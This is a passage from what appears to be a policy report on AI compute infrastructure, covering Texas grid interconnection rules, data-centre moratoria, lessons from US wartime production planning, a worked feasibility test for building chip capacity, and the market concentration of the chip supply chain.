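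A 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 6, makes applicants seeking to connect 75 megawatts or more disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state, prove that they control a site and commit money before ERCOT, the grid operator, studies the project. Most projects also had to put up $50,000 per megawatt by 24 July to join Batch Zero, ERCOT's first group study, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). In September ERCOT conditionally placed 204 projects (66.4 gigawatts) in its top tier and 158 (127.9 gigawatts) in a second. It excluded 373 (302.2 gigawatts).

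| Measure | Gigawatts | Multiple of the record peak |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 474 | 5.2 |
| Data centres, about 90 percent of requests | 427 | 4.7 |
| ERCOT's two accepted tiers | 194 | 2.1 |
| Planned Texas data centres tracked by Cleanview | 99 | 1.1 |
| ERCOT's top tier | 66 | 0.7 |
| Operating Texas data centres tracked by Cleanview | 7 | 0.1 |

The figures from Cleanview, a market-research company, come from Getlen (2026), *New York’s Temporary Data Center Moratorium Could Mean Permanent Losses*. ERCOT's three groups add up to 496.5 gigawatts, more than the 474 in the queue, so the queue must have grown or ERCOT must have counted differently. ERCOT excluded about 60 percent of the power it sorted. Industry insiders told Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy that a similar share of requests, two-thirds, disappear when developers have to pay.

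Deposits screen out developers without money better than they screen out duplicate requests. The company with three 500-megawatt requests would have to deposit $75 million. Under draft rules, a project that withdraws gets back only 20 percent of what remains after the utility's costs. If those rules apply to this deposit, dropping two of the requests would cost the company at least $40 million. But the Carnegie model implies that opening a 500-megawatt site three months sooner is worth about $890 million, so filing duplicates could still make financial sense, and catching them depends on the disclosure rule.

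Even the top tier is more than three times the capacity of all the sites in Epoch AI's dataset, so some of it will probably never be built. If it were all built and used the average 60 to 80 percent of its capacity, it would consume 40 to 53 gigawatts. That would still add a huge load to the grid, but planning for it is very different from planning for 474 gigawatts. The pause may have made such planning harder in the short run, since officials warned that it could affect ERCOT's long-term forecast (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*).

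### Moratoria and bills

New York imposed the first statewide moratorium on large new data centres on 14 July 2026. The state won't issue discretionary environmental permits for new data centres of 50 megawatts or more unless the application was already complete. The pause will last until officials finish the common environmental standards they are writing, or for a year at most, according to Reuters' *New York becomes the first state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026).

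Governor Kathy Hochul used an executive order instead of signing a stricter bill that the legislature had passed in June. The bill sets a threshold of 20 megawatts and would require utilities to create a separate class of service for large data centres, according to Mondaq's *Using Temporary Pauses To Develop Permanent Regulation*. Dalban (2026) reported in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* that the bill was on its way to her desk in early December.

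Maine's legislature passed a moratorium in April, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. Counts of states with such bills range from six to fourteen, depending on the date and the definition of a restriction. The figure of fourteen comes from *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026).

Most of the restrictions in force are local. By August, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction (Aton, 2026, *Coming to a county near you*). Local governments don't always have the power to do this. Hood County, Texas, rejected a ban after a state senator threatened legal action and said the county lacked the authority (KBIA, 2026, *Temporarily banning data centers draws interest from some state, local officials*). Several other places have withdrawn or replaced their bans after developers went to court.

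In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have introduced bills to stop all new data centres until a law protects the public from the dangers of AI. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy think this proposal is unlikely to take effect. According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), Senator Mark Warner has proposed a milder measure that would deny bonus depreciation to AI data centres without a green-building certificate. By the Carnegie estimate, losing that deduction costs a 100-megawatt site only $61 million, or 0.6 percent of its value, so builders would probably get the certificate if it were cheap and otherwise do without the deduction.

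### Who should pay for the power?

A utility usually builds lines and substations first and recovers the money from customers over many years. Suppose it spends $300 million to serve a data centre and needs to recover $30 million a year. If the data centre pays according to its use and uses only half the power it requested, other customers must pay the remaining $15 million a year.

Regulators can prevent this with a minimum bill. In November, the staff of the Texas utility commission proposed a standard contract that would charge large customers the full cost of their connection facilities. It would also base a minimum bill on the peak demand in the contract, so a developer that asked for too much power would bear the cost itself.

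The cost of generation is harder to assign. A data centre that pays for all the power lines it needs can still raise electricity prices for everyone if demand grows faster than supply. Virginia's legislative audit commission found that, without constraints, the state's power demand would double within ten years, mainly because of data centres. It thought building enough infrastructure for even half of this demand would be very difficult.

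In March 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and others signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, committing to build, bring or buy the generation their data centres need and to pay for the grid upgrades. The pledge is voluntary, and state regulators set most household electricity rates, so its effect will depend on whether states write the same terms into contracts and rates.

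### Building faster or slower

Builders mainly want predictability. When Maine passed its moratorium, Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, a trade association, said it was a signal to all industries that the state might ban them if they became unpopular, according to AP's *Data Center Boom Meets Resistance in Maine* (2026). The objection is fair for sudden pauses but weaker for New York's, which exempts completed applications and has an end date. Builders also point to the economic benefits. Virginia's audit commission credits the industry with 74,000 jobs and $9.1 billion a year for the state's economy.

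Residents often doubt that their town will benefit much. In Abilene, Oracle representatives promised 1,000 long-term jobs, but the Texas Tribune reported that running the campus takes about 100 people. The city should still collect about $30 million a year after its tax abatement, and its sales tax revenue rose by 34 percent. But rents rose by nearly 50 percent, so a tenant and the city treasurer could reasonably disagree about whether the project was worth it. In Maine, supporters of a moratorium mostly wanted communities to have an early say, which a government can provide without stopping construction.

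Grid operators worry about building too little capacity for the data centres that go ahead, or too much because some proposed projects are never built. Data centres that could reduce their demand on the grid at times would help with both problems. The International Energy Agency estimates that the United States and the EU could accommodate about 110 gigawatts of new data centres if these reduced their demand 1 percent of the time. Data-centre operators say they can't shut down critical services for hours, but they could use batteries or move some work to other regions.

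A state moratorium can help residents who oppose a nearby data centre, but it does little to slow AI development if the investment moves elsewhere. Digital Realty, a data-centre operator, said New York's pause would probably have that effect. Cleanview counted only 205 megawatts of large data centres in New York, compared with about 7,000 in Texas and 17,000 in Virginia.

A national moratorium would have much more effect. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy object that it would give up the benefits of AI and let authoritarian countries take the lead. The second objection is strong if the United States stops alone, but it would be much weaker if China accepted the same limit and each side could check that the other was complying.

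## Allocating scarce inputs: what wartime production planning shows

A government can approve every data centre that companies propose and still not get the computing capacity it wants, because there may not be enough memory, chip packaging or power for all of them. At present, prices and long-term contracts mostly determine which projects get these inputs when they are scarce. The best-documented case of a government allocating scarce inputs itself is the United States between 1940 and 1943. Its officials tried several ways of sharing out materials and learned, after a bitter argument, to check military goals against what the economy could produce.

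### Why priority ratings failed

Under the first system, procurement officers rated each military contract, and manufacturers had to fill the highest-rated orders first. *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) explains why this broke down. Nobody could blame an officer for a late delivery if he had given the contract the top rating, A-1, so officers gave it to more and more contracts. Contractors could also rate the orders they placed with their own suppliers, and they tended to choose A-1 too. In November 1941 officials split A-1 into ten grades, and later they added still higher ratings.

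More grades couldn't solve the problem. If a mill can make 100 tons of steel a month and has top-rated orders for 150, the rating doesn't help it choose which 50 tons to refuse. A manufacturer with too many top-rated orders had to fill them in the order they arrived. The Navy might therefore get electrical equipment for ships a year away from launch while the Army waited for something urgent, according to the official history *Full Tide of War*. Inspectors found steel in some shipyards that the yards couldn't use for 18 months, while the country badly needed escort ships. *Wartime Lessons for Industrial Mobilization in a Time of Pandemic* (Biddle and Biddle, 2020) recounts that the Higgins shipyard had to give up a contract for cargo ships only months after signing it because it couldn't get steel.

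In January 1942 President Roosevelt created the War Production Board to direct industrial mobilization, with Donald Nelson, a Sears executive, as chairman. The board could allocate materials and compel any company to accept a war order. But Nelson let the Army and Navy keep placing their own contracts, so he controlled the supply of materials but not the demand for them. *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II* (Gropman, 1996) suggests that he may have had no realistic alternative, since the services had always bought their own weapons. The services ordered far too much, and the government helped pay for some new factories that had no chance of getting the raw materials they needed.

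The board then tried to ration materials plant by plant. Under its Production Requirements Plan, each manufacturer reported its needs and stocks, and the board told it how much it could buy. The plan became compulsory for about 10,000 large contractors in October 1942. The reports helped the board find large excess stocks, but it had too few staff to make so many decisions well.

### The feasibility dispute

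No method of allocating materials can meet demands that exceed what the economy can produce. In January 1942, the board calculated that the military programmes for the year added up to about $60 billion, but it estimated that the economy could produce about $40 billion.

The economist Simon Kuznets studied the gap for the board's Planning Committee, which Robert Nathan chaired. The Hoover Institution's *Jim Lacey. Keep From All Thoughtful Men*, a review of a book on the dispute, describes his method. Kuznets estimated how much national output would be left after essential civilian needs, then compared the programmes with the supply of raw materials, factories, machine tools and labour. Some machine tools were so scarce that manufacturers would need more than two years to supply what the 1942 programme required. Nathan separated goals into those feasible at the time, those that would need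 an all-out effort, and those that would need ideal conditions. Without this distinction, officials who seem to disagree about whether a goal is feasible may only disagree about how hard people will try.

In October 1942 Nathan told the board that the 1943 programmes, which totalled $115 billion, were impossible. The board disagreed with people who thought high goals would at least encourage manufacturers. It said impossible goals led factories to make too many of the easy items and too few of the hard ones needed to complete a weapon. Such goals also justified building unneeded factories and caused more important programmes to miss their targets.

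General Brehon Somervell, the Army's chief of supply, said the data were unreliable and the economists knew nothing about production. He wanted their report "carefully hidden from the eyes of thoughtful men". After about two weeks of argument, the military accepted that its goals shouldn't be far above the estimated maximum, according to HistoryNet. Nelson, with the president's support, asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff to revise the whole programme.

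The Army's supply programme for 1942 had been shrinking for months:

| Date in 1942 | Army programme for the year |
|---|---|
| 1 February | $62 billion |
| 6 April | $45 billion |
| 29 May | $38 billion |
| 1 September | $40 billion |
| 12 November | $31 billion |

The last figure roughly matches what industry delivered. But only seven weeks of the year remained by mid-November, so that cut did little more than reflect what had already happened. The cuts for 1943 were more useful because they came before manufacturers had committed all the materials.

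According to the review, the economists delayed the invasion of Europe from 1943 to 1944. They probably contributed to the delay, although the Allies had other reasons to wait, including their campaign in the Mediterranean. *The size of the U.S. armed forces during World War II* (2001) also links the dispute to a key decision about how many people would serve in the military.

Kuznets and Nathan were right that the goals were too high, but the board's estimates were somewhat pessimistic. Industry produced about $44 billion in 1942, about 10 percent more than the estimated maximum. Nelson also doubted that the country could properly equip armed forces of 10.8 million, but it eventually equipped over a million more. A feasibility test should therefore give a range, and officials should repeat it as factories improve.

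Wartime dollar totals, like exaflop figures, are hard to compare. For 1942, the board's later statistics give $31.6 billion for munitions alone and $66.1 billion with construction and new factories included, while Time reported Nelson's figure of $59 billion for war production. Output in 1943 was $79.8 billion on the broadest of these measures, far below $115 billion, but the two figures may not cover exactly the same things.

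### How the Controlled Materials Plan worked

In November 1942 the board announced the Controlled Materials Plan, designed mainly by Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker. He chose to ration only steel, copper and aluminium. Nearly every weapon needed at least one of them, so an agency that could not exceed its share of metal would also have to limit its demand for labour and other materials.

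Every quarter, the Army, the Navy and the other agencies that ordered goods told the board how much of each metal they needed. They based these figures on lists of the metal in each product, which subcontractors passed up to the main contractors. A committee compared the requests with the expected supply and gave each agency a fixed allotment. The agency then had to cut its programme to fit and divide the allotment among its main contractors, who passed shares on to their suppliers. Companies that made standard parts for many customers got their allotments straight from the board. Each order carried an allotment number, which worked like a ration ticket at the metal mill. Cheating could mean a $10,000 fine, a year in prison or both.

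The main difference from priority ratings was that tickets could not total more than the available supply. An officer could give every contract an A-1 rating without giving anything up, but an agency that used its steel for one ship had less for the next. The board set the totals and let the military choose among its own weapons, so it no longer had to judge thousands of separate plants.

Landon-Lane and Rockoff give the figures for the last quarter of 1943:

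| Metal | Expected supply | Agencies' requests | Allotted to agencies | Passed on to main contractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon steel (million short tons) | 15.4 | 19.6 | 16.7 | 15.9 |
| Copper (million pounds) | 345 | 450 | 364 | 331 |
| Aluminium (million pounds) | 782 | 803 | 728 | 686 |

The agencies asked for 27 percent more carbon steel than the mills were expected to make, partly because they knew the board would cut their requests. The board also allotted more steel than the mills would make, apparently to keep pressure on them. It could do this safely because some tickets went unused. Like the agencies, developers have an incentive to ask the Texas grid for more power than they will use.

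Rationing metal didn't guarantee a supply of finished parts. A shipyard might have all its steel but lack valves or motors. In February 1943 the board therefore began approving delivery schedules for the scarcest components. It also tried to trace critical parts through every subcontractor to the ship or tank they were meant for, but gave up a year later because of the paperwork.

### Did the plan cause the production boom?

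Many historians have credited the Controlled Materials Plan with winning the production war, since munitions output rose from $31.6 billion in 1942 to $56.4 billion in 1943. Landon-Lane and Rockoff argue that the plan came too late to explain the increase. It became compulsory only in July 1943, when monthly output had already reached 86 percent of its wartime peak. In their statistical tests, growth in most types of munitions sped up in January 1942, just after Pearl Harbor, and slowed in late 1943 or in 1944. Only ammunition sped up in between, in February 1943, before the plan was in force. They also note that companies don't usually leave ration tickets unused when a material is truly scarce.

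New factories may simply have taken time to build, and high profits may have drawn companies into war production. Corporate profits after tax rose by about 40 percent between 1939 and 1942.

This is strong evidence that the plan didn't cause the boom, but much weaker evidence against the feasibility test, since the cuts came months earlier, while output was still rising fast. It also doesn't prove that prices alone would have been enough. Biddle and Biddle report that scrap dealers held back 2 million tons of metal in 1942 while steel mills badly needed it. They blame the market, but the dealers were waiting for the government to raise a price ceiling, so badly set price controls were partly to blame.

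Other historians doubt that the boom was as impressive as people remember. The economic historian Alexander Field argues in *The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization for the Second World War* (2022) that manufacturing productivity fell during the war. Companies had to make unfamiliar products amid shortages and constant disruption, and much of what they learned was of little use in peacetime. Kuznets estimated during the war that war industries in early 1943 were only about 75 percent as efficient as comparable industries had been in 1939. Gropman does not consider the boom a miracle either, because America had abundant raw materials, a large skilled workforce and safety from bombing.

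### Factories that governments paid for

Companies were reluctant to build factories that might be useless after the war, so the government paid for many of them. The U.S. Senate's *Outlines of Problems of Conversion from War Production* put the cost of war plants and facilities at about $15 billion. Commonly, the federal Defense Plant Corporation owned the factory and leased it to a private company, which ran it and often had an option to buy it. The senators warned that building plants with no resale value was a kind of waste that received too little attention.

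Ownership also let the government bring competition into the aluminium industry. Before the war, Alcoa was the only American company making new aluminium. Its output tripled between 1941 and 1943, largely because of government contracts for new plants. After the war the government passed many of these plants to two newer rivals, Reynolds and Kaiser, and by 1950 Alcoa had only about half of the country's capacity. A government that owns a data centre can at least decide later who gets the building and the power connection, even when the chips inside are nearly worthless. Tax breaks for a private data centre don't give it that choice.

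Britain started earlier, paying from 1936 for "shadow factories", which car companies managed alongside their own plants to make aircraft engines and, later, whole aircraft. Building them before the war gave the managers time to learn, but it didn't always work. The Nuffield car company was so slow to make Spitfires at Castle Bromwich, near Birmingham, that in May 1940 the government handed the factory to Vickers, which owned the firm that had designed the plane. This suggests that the choice of operator matters as much as the early start. A modern equivalent of a shadow factory would be a site with buildings and power ready before the chips arrive.

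### A feasibility test for one million chips

To apply the wartime test to AI, suppose a government wants one million new AI chips running within a year. Each chip needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and a factory must package it. If the chips are GB200s, each also needs about 2.51 kilowatts of power, including overheads. The supply figures in this table are invented.

| Input | Needed for one million chips | Available within the year | Chips this allows |
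|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 8 million stacks | 6.8 million stacks | 850,000 |
| Packaging | 1 million chips | 720,000 chips | 720,000 |
| Power | 2.5 gigawatts | 1.5 gigawatts | 598,000 |

The plan can deliver only about 598,000 working chips, because power runs out first. Adding or averaging the shortages would give the wrong answer, since a chip needs both memory and electricity to work. For the same reason, a subsidy for memory factories wouldn't add any working chips that year.

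On Nathan's three levels, about 598,000 chips are feasible as things stand, 720,000 might be with an all-out effort, and a million might be only under ideal conditions. In an all-out effort, the government might add 500 megawatts of on-site gas turbines. This would raise the power limit to 797,000 chips, but packaging would then be the scarcest input and hold the total to 720,000. Reaching a million would require more of all three inputs at once.

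If ministers kept the original goal anyway, buyers might order every chip that the packaging factories could finish, and about 122,000 chips would then have no electricity to run on. At an illustrative price of $40,000 each, about $4.9 billion of chips would lose value in a warehouse, when another buyer might have had the power to run them.

The wartime board also learned to plan by quarter. If only 0.5 of the 1.5 gigawatts is ready by the end of June, at most 199,000 chips can be running by then. Chips that arrive before their power connection will sit idle, as the steel did in the shipyards.

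The goal should be stated in H100-equivalents. A million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips could run on the same 1.5 gigawatts as 598,000 GB200s but would provide less than half as much computing.

Officials would need something like Eberstadt's allotments to share out the 598,000 chips. Universities, ministries and companies could all call their projects urgent, but officials could allot each chip to only one of them. Rationing memory would be most like rationing steel, since nearly all leading AI chips use it, but only three firms make it and most governments have no authority over them. A typical government could ration only grid power and the chips it buys itself.

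Allotments can also limit production. In early 1942 Nelson stopped the production of cars and then banned iron and steel in more than 400 civilian products. A government that wanted fewer AI chips could likewise allot them less power, although companies might build their own generators or move abroad.

### What American law allows now

The Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress passed during the Korean War, keeps several of these powers available. Most of them expire unless Congress renews them.

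Under the Defense Production Act, the government can make American companies accept orders needed for national defence and fill them before others. Orders rated DX go ahead of those rated DO, and both go ahead of ordinary business. Defence officials keep DX for a small number of top programmes, which should prevent the overuse that ruined the A-1 rating in the Second World War. The act also lets the president allocate materials directly, though he must meet stricter conditions before controlling distribution in the civilian market. The government can expand factories through loans, grants and promises to buy their output, and it can require companies to provide information about the industries that defence relies on.

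In AI policy, the Defense Production Act is best known as the legal basis for the reporting rule in President Biden's order of October 2023, which has since been revoked. Earlier that year, Biden had also authorised spending under the act to expand the production of circuit boards and advanced packaging, but neither measure rationed AI chips.

The act's definition of national defence is broad enough to include energy and critical infrastructure, so a president could probably give selected data centres priority for American-made transformers or turbines. But a rated order has no legal force over a memory factory in South Korea or a packaging plant in Taiwan. Priority also doesn't increase the supply of transformers, so another customer, perhaps a town replacing an old one, would have to wait longer.

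### A Manhattan Project for AI?

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to develop artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental work). It proposed long-term government contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also recommended that the secretary of defence give the DX rating to items in the "artificial intelligence ecosystem".

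That last proposal risks repeating the mistake of 1941. The AI ecosystem could include chips, servers, cables, cooling units, generators and transformers, many of which also go to hospitals, factories and military bases. If all of them got the top rating, the rating would no longer help a supplier choose between two AI projects, and it could delay other defence programmes. A fixed allotment for one named project would be safer.

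Epoch AI estimated in 2025 how large such a project could be if the government spent about 0.8 percent of GDP a year on it (roughly $244 billion), a share similar to the Apollo programme's at its peak. If the project pooled the country's resources, it could have the equivalent of 27 million H100s by the end of 2027 and train a model with 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-4. The training would take about 108 days if the chips ran at 40 percent of their rated 8-bit speed.

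The biggest American technology companies are spending almost three times as much on clusters in 2026, so the money no longer looks extraordinary. The number of chips still does, because it is within the range of 24 to 41 million H100-equivalents that all the world's data centres together probably had running in late 2026. If the fleet consisted of GB200s, its computing equipment alone would need more than 22 gigawatts, although newer chips would need less.

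A national project would therefore mostly have to pool chips that companies would otherwise use separately, leaving those companies with less capacity to serve their customers. It might also push China to pool its own chips. Supporters would answer that China may do so anyway, but that is a reason to compare the project with a negotiated limit as well as with doing nothing.

### Where the wartime comparison breaks down

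Two studies from the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington defence think tank, warn against copying the 1940s too closely, even for weapons production. *Arsenal of Democracy* (Hacker, 2025) concludes that the wartime effort is "more useful as an aspiration than as a model". The United States then had years to prepare, was mostly safe from attack, controlled vast raw materials and had the world's largest reserve of idle industrial capacity. Even with these advantages, mobilisation took several years, when planners had expected it to take 18 months.

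AI planners have less control over their inputs than Nelson had. Most of the steel, copper and aluminium he rationed came from mills under American law, while much of the memory and packaging for AI chips comes from East Asia. They also have fewer factories to convert. *Arsenal in Transition* (Wanek, 2026) finds that even switching from cars to tanks was difficult, because car makers lacked suitable tools and the designs kept changing. A car factory can't be refitted to make advanced memory at all. Finished computing capacity is easier to convert. A cloud company could move many of its chips from advertising to scientific research within days, although secret work would still need separate, secure buildings.

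Chips also lose their value quickly. Frequent design changes slowed wartime factories, and Wanek recommends simpler weapons that companies can make in large numbers. A planner who froze the design of an AI chip might get more chips, but they would fall behind competitors' chips within a year or two. Stockpiled chips would become outdated too. Transformers, substations and buildings last for decades, so they are much better to build early.

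The biggest difference is in demand. Wartime officials argued about quantities, but they could calculate how many rifles and trucks they needed from the number of soldiers. Demand for AI chips has no such starting point, and the next algorithm may change it. A feasibility test can rule out a plan for a million chips, but it can't show that 598,000 is a sensible number to buy. Governments can reduce the risk of buying the wrong number by ordering in stages and preparing more sites with power than they fill at first.

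Hacker still thinks that the main lesson of the war is to plan in detail before a crisis. For AI, the part of that planning that takes the fewest resources is a regular feasibility test. Planners who win an argument with such a test can't be sure that officials will keep running it. According to the published minutes of the War Production Board's Planning Committee, the board abolished the committee in June 1943, less than nine months after Nathan presented its findings.

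## Managing dependence on a few suppliers

A feasibility test will often show that the scarcest input comes from a foreign company. An AI chip passes through several industries on its way to a data centre, and at most stages one to three companies do nearly all the work. Many governments would like more suppliers, or at least suppliers closer to home. But the small number of factories is also the main reason that tracking new AI chips might be feasible.

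### Who leads at each stage

The first stage is lithography, in which a machine uses light to print circuits on a silicon disc called a wafer. Printing the most advanced chips requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes EUV machines.

Most AI chip companies pay a contract manufacturer, or foundry, to make the chips they design. The Taiwanese company TSMC earned 72.5 percent of the world's foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce in Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). That figure includes sales of simpler chips for consumer products. TSMC's share of the advanced processors that AI needs is even higher.

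High-bandwidth memory is a kind of DRAM, the working memory in nearly all computers. Only Samsung and SK hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States make it, but published market shares usually cover all DRAM. Samsung had 38 percent of DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, SK hynix 29, Micron 21 and China's CXMT 9, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026). The order may differ for high-bandwidth memory, where SK hynix led in the previous generation and an analyst at the research firm Counterpoint expects Samsung to lead next year.

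TSMC also dominates advanced packaging, with a process called CoWoS that joins processor and memory through a thin layer of fine wiring. TSMC's chief executive called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" in July, according to Wang's *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (2026). According to 聯合新聞網's *AI晶片封裝面積持續放大* (2026), TrendForce expects the latest version of CoWoS to remain the usual choice until at least 2028, though Google may adopt a rival Intel process in 2027 and Amazon is testing it.

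Packaging orders also roughly show which companies lead in chip design. Morgan Stanley forecast that Nvidia would need 780,000 of the 1.384 million CoWoS wafers that major customers want in 2026, or 56 percent, according to 华尔街见闻's *谁在抢CoWoS？*. For 2027, the forecast is 1.2 million of 2.682 million, or 45 percent. Yang (2026) reported in *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* that the bank expects AMD's share of TSMC's packaging to rise. These percentages only approximate shares of AI chips, because some of Nvidia's wafers become general-purpose processors and network switches.

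| Stage | Leading share | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML, 100% | EUV machines |
| Fabrication | TSMC, 72.5% (mid-2026) | Revenue of all foundries |
| Memory | Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, 88% together (autumn 2026) | Revenue from all DRAM |
| Packaging | TSMC, a large majority | Packaging for leading AI chips; no exact figure |
| Chip design | Nvidia, about 56% (2026 forecast) | Demand for CoWoS wafers |
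| Data-centre ownership | Five American companies, 71% together (end of 2025) | AI compute worldwide |

### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

Competition authorities often measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds the squares of every company's percentage share. A monopoly scores 10,000 (100²), while a market of a hundred companies with 1 percent each scores 100. Squaring makes a large company count for much more than several small ones with the same combined share. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

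For the ten largest foundries in the second quarter of 2026, the sum is:

72.5² + 5.9² + 5.4² + 3.9² + 3.2² + 2.3² + (4 × 0.8²) ≈ 5,354

All the other foundries together have 3.5 percent of the market and would add about 3 points at most. TSMC accounts for 5,256 points, so its rivals hardly affect the index. The index also rose from about 4,300 in 2024 to about 5,000 in 2025, based on the annual shares in Evertiq's *AI demand lifts top foundries' Q4 revenue, Samsung gains share* (2026).

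EUV lithography scores 10,000 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration, the maximum, which means it has a single supplier. DRAM as a whole scores about 2,800, but high-bandwidth memory has only three producers, so it must score at least 3,333. Data-centre ownership is much less concentrated. Google has about 25 percent of AI compute, and the next four companies share 46 percent. If those four had equal shares, the five companies would score about 1,150. The true figure is higher because their shares are unequal, but it is probably below 1,800.

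The index counts companies, so it doesn't show whether they are all in the same place. Suppose Taiwan split TSMC into ten equal companies. The foundry index would fall from about 5,350 to 620, which looks like a very competitive market, but a blockade of Taiwan would cut off just as many chips. Conversely, TSMC's new factories in Arizona make the supply safer without changing the index.

Grouping the foundries by home country gives a better idea of this risk. The four Taiwanese companies in the top ten together have 78 percent of revenue, and the index by country is about 6,200. This is still a rough guide, since companies also have factories abroad.

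### High prices, lost supply and private power

Dependence on a few suppliers can make chips expensive, expose a country to a sudden loss of supply, or give a few companies too much power over AI. A government should decide which of these problems concerns it most, because the remedies differ.

A shortage has made memory chips much more expensive. DRAM revenue reached almost $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 369 percent more than a year earlier, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元* (2026). Most of the increase came from higher prices, since shipments grew by only about 4 percent over the quarter. The main new factories won't start production until 2028.

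Concentration can't fully explain these prices. In the second quarter, ordinary DRAM prices surged while high-bandwidth memory, which has fewer makers, was cheaper than a year earlier, according to Herald Business' *Micron closes in on SK hynix in DRAM market share* (2026). The lack of factories therefore seems to matter more than the number of sellers, although having few sellers probably makes it easier for all of them to add factories slowly.

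A country can lose its supply through war, most obviously over Taiwan, or because another government withholds exports to exert pressure. China has a strong hold on rare earths, metals that many electronic products need. The Trump administration complains that Beijing hasn't relaxed its export restrictions enough, according to Jiji Press' *Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security*. The United States also uses its position as a supplier by requiring licences for exports of advanced chips.

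A country that leads one stage of the AI supply chain can still depend on others for the rest. South Korea makes much of the world's high-bandwidth memory, yet in June 2026 Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy listed it among the American allies with no major publicly known concentration of working AI chips. It could threaten to withhold memory, but it would still need someone else's data centres.

The companies that own those data centres can decide who trains and runs large models, and on what terms. Shortages earlier in the supply chain strengthen their position. SK hynix has signed long-term agreements with 14 major customers for at least half of its production capacity in 2027 and 2028, according to UA.News' *Global NAND revenue rose 23% in Q3 2026* (2026). Buyers without such an agreement, perhaps universities or new cloud companies, have to compete for the remaining capacity.

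Solving one of these problems can easily make another worse. Apple has reportedly lobbied the Trump administration for permission to use CXMT's chips because memory prices are so high. CXMT plans a second factory in Beijing that should raise its output to about 600,000 wafers a month, close to Samsung's 650,000 to 700,000. Buying from CXMT would help with prices but also give China a way to cut off American electronics companies' memory supply.

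| Remedy | What it helps with | What it can worsen |
|---|---|---|
| Buying Chinese memory | High prices | Exposure to Chinese coercion |
| Signing long-term contracts | Security of supply for the buyer | Shortages for smaller buyers |
| Paying the leading company to build at home | Loss of supply through war | The leading company's power |
| Requiring domestic chips | Exposure to foreign coercion | Cost, and the amount of computing available |
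| Pooling with allies | Dependence on rivals | Dependence on the strongest ally |

### Subsidies, shareholdings and competition cases

Governments most commonly respond by helping to pay for factories. In November 2024 the US Commerce Department awarded TSMC up to $6.6 billion towards three factories in Arizona, about a tenth of their expected cost. Japan has helped pay for a TSMC factory in Kumamoto. These subsidies make sense as protection against losing chip supplies in a war over Taiwan, but they do nothing to reduce TSMC's market share, which has kept rising.

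A factory for one stage of chipmaking does little to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers if the next stage is still abroad. A processor made in Arizona can't be used for AI until it is joined to its memory, a step called advanced packaging. TSMC has five advanced packaging plants in Taiwan, is building more there, and plans two in Arizona, according to DonanımHaber's *TSMC talebe yetişemiyor*.

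In August 2025 the United States also agreed to take a stake of about 10 percent in Intel for $8.9 billion, using grant money it had awarded but not yet paid. Intel is one of the few companies that could offer an alternative to TSMC in both fabrication and packaging, so supporting it could reduce both concentration and the risk from war. But the government took no seat on the board, so it has little control over the company. The stake also gives it a financial reason to favour Intel over other newcomers when buying chips or writing rules.

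Competition authorities can stop dominant companies from getting stronger. In December 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission sued to block Nvidia's purchase of Arm, whose processor designs many of Nvidia's rivals use, and the companies dropped the deal two months later. In September 2025 China's market regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken Chinese competition law after an earlier acquisition. The announcement came during trade talks with the United States, so it may have been partly a bargaining move.

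The methods used in these cases can't create a second ASML, because nobody else has mastered its technology. The American government could weaken Alcoa's aluminium monopoly after the Second World War because it owned the factories it handed to rivals. Today's governments have no comparable stock of advanced chip plants.

China combines subsidies with pressure on buyers to choose domestic chips. Its national chip fund raised 344 billion yuan, nearly $50 billion, for a third round of investment in 2024. So far these policies haven't raised China's share of foundry revenue. The country's three largest foundries had 8.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026, down from about 9.7 percent in 2022, according to 聯合新聞網's *陸三大晶圓代工廠第2季合計市占率8.5% 低於去年水準* (2026). They mostly added capacity for older kinds of chips, while demand grew fastest for advanced ones.

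The policy could still be working despite that decline, because China mainly wants a supply that the United States can't cut off. SMIC's revenue grew by 16 percent in 2025, partly because Chinese customers wanted domestic suppliers, while TSMC's grew by 36 percent.

### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

Few countries could afford to build the whole supply chain at home, so many are trying to pool theirs. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy argue that not even the United States can build the world's AI infrastructure alone, and that a coalition of democracies could combine its members' land, power, capital and suppliers.

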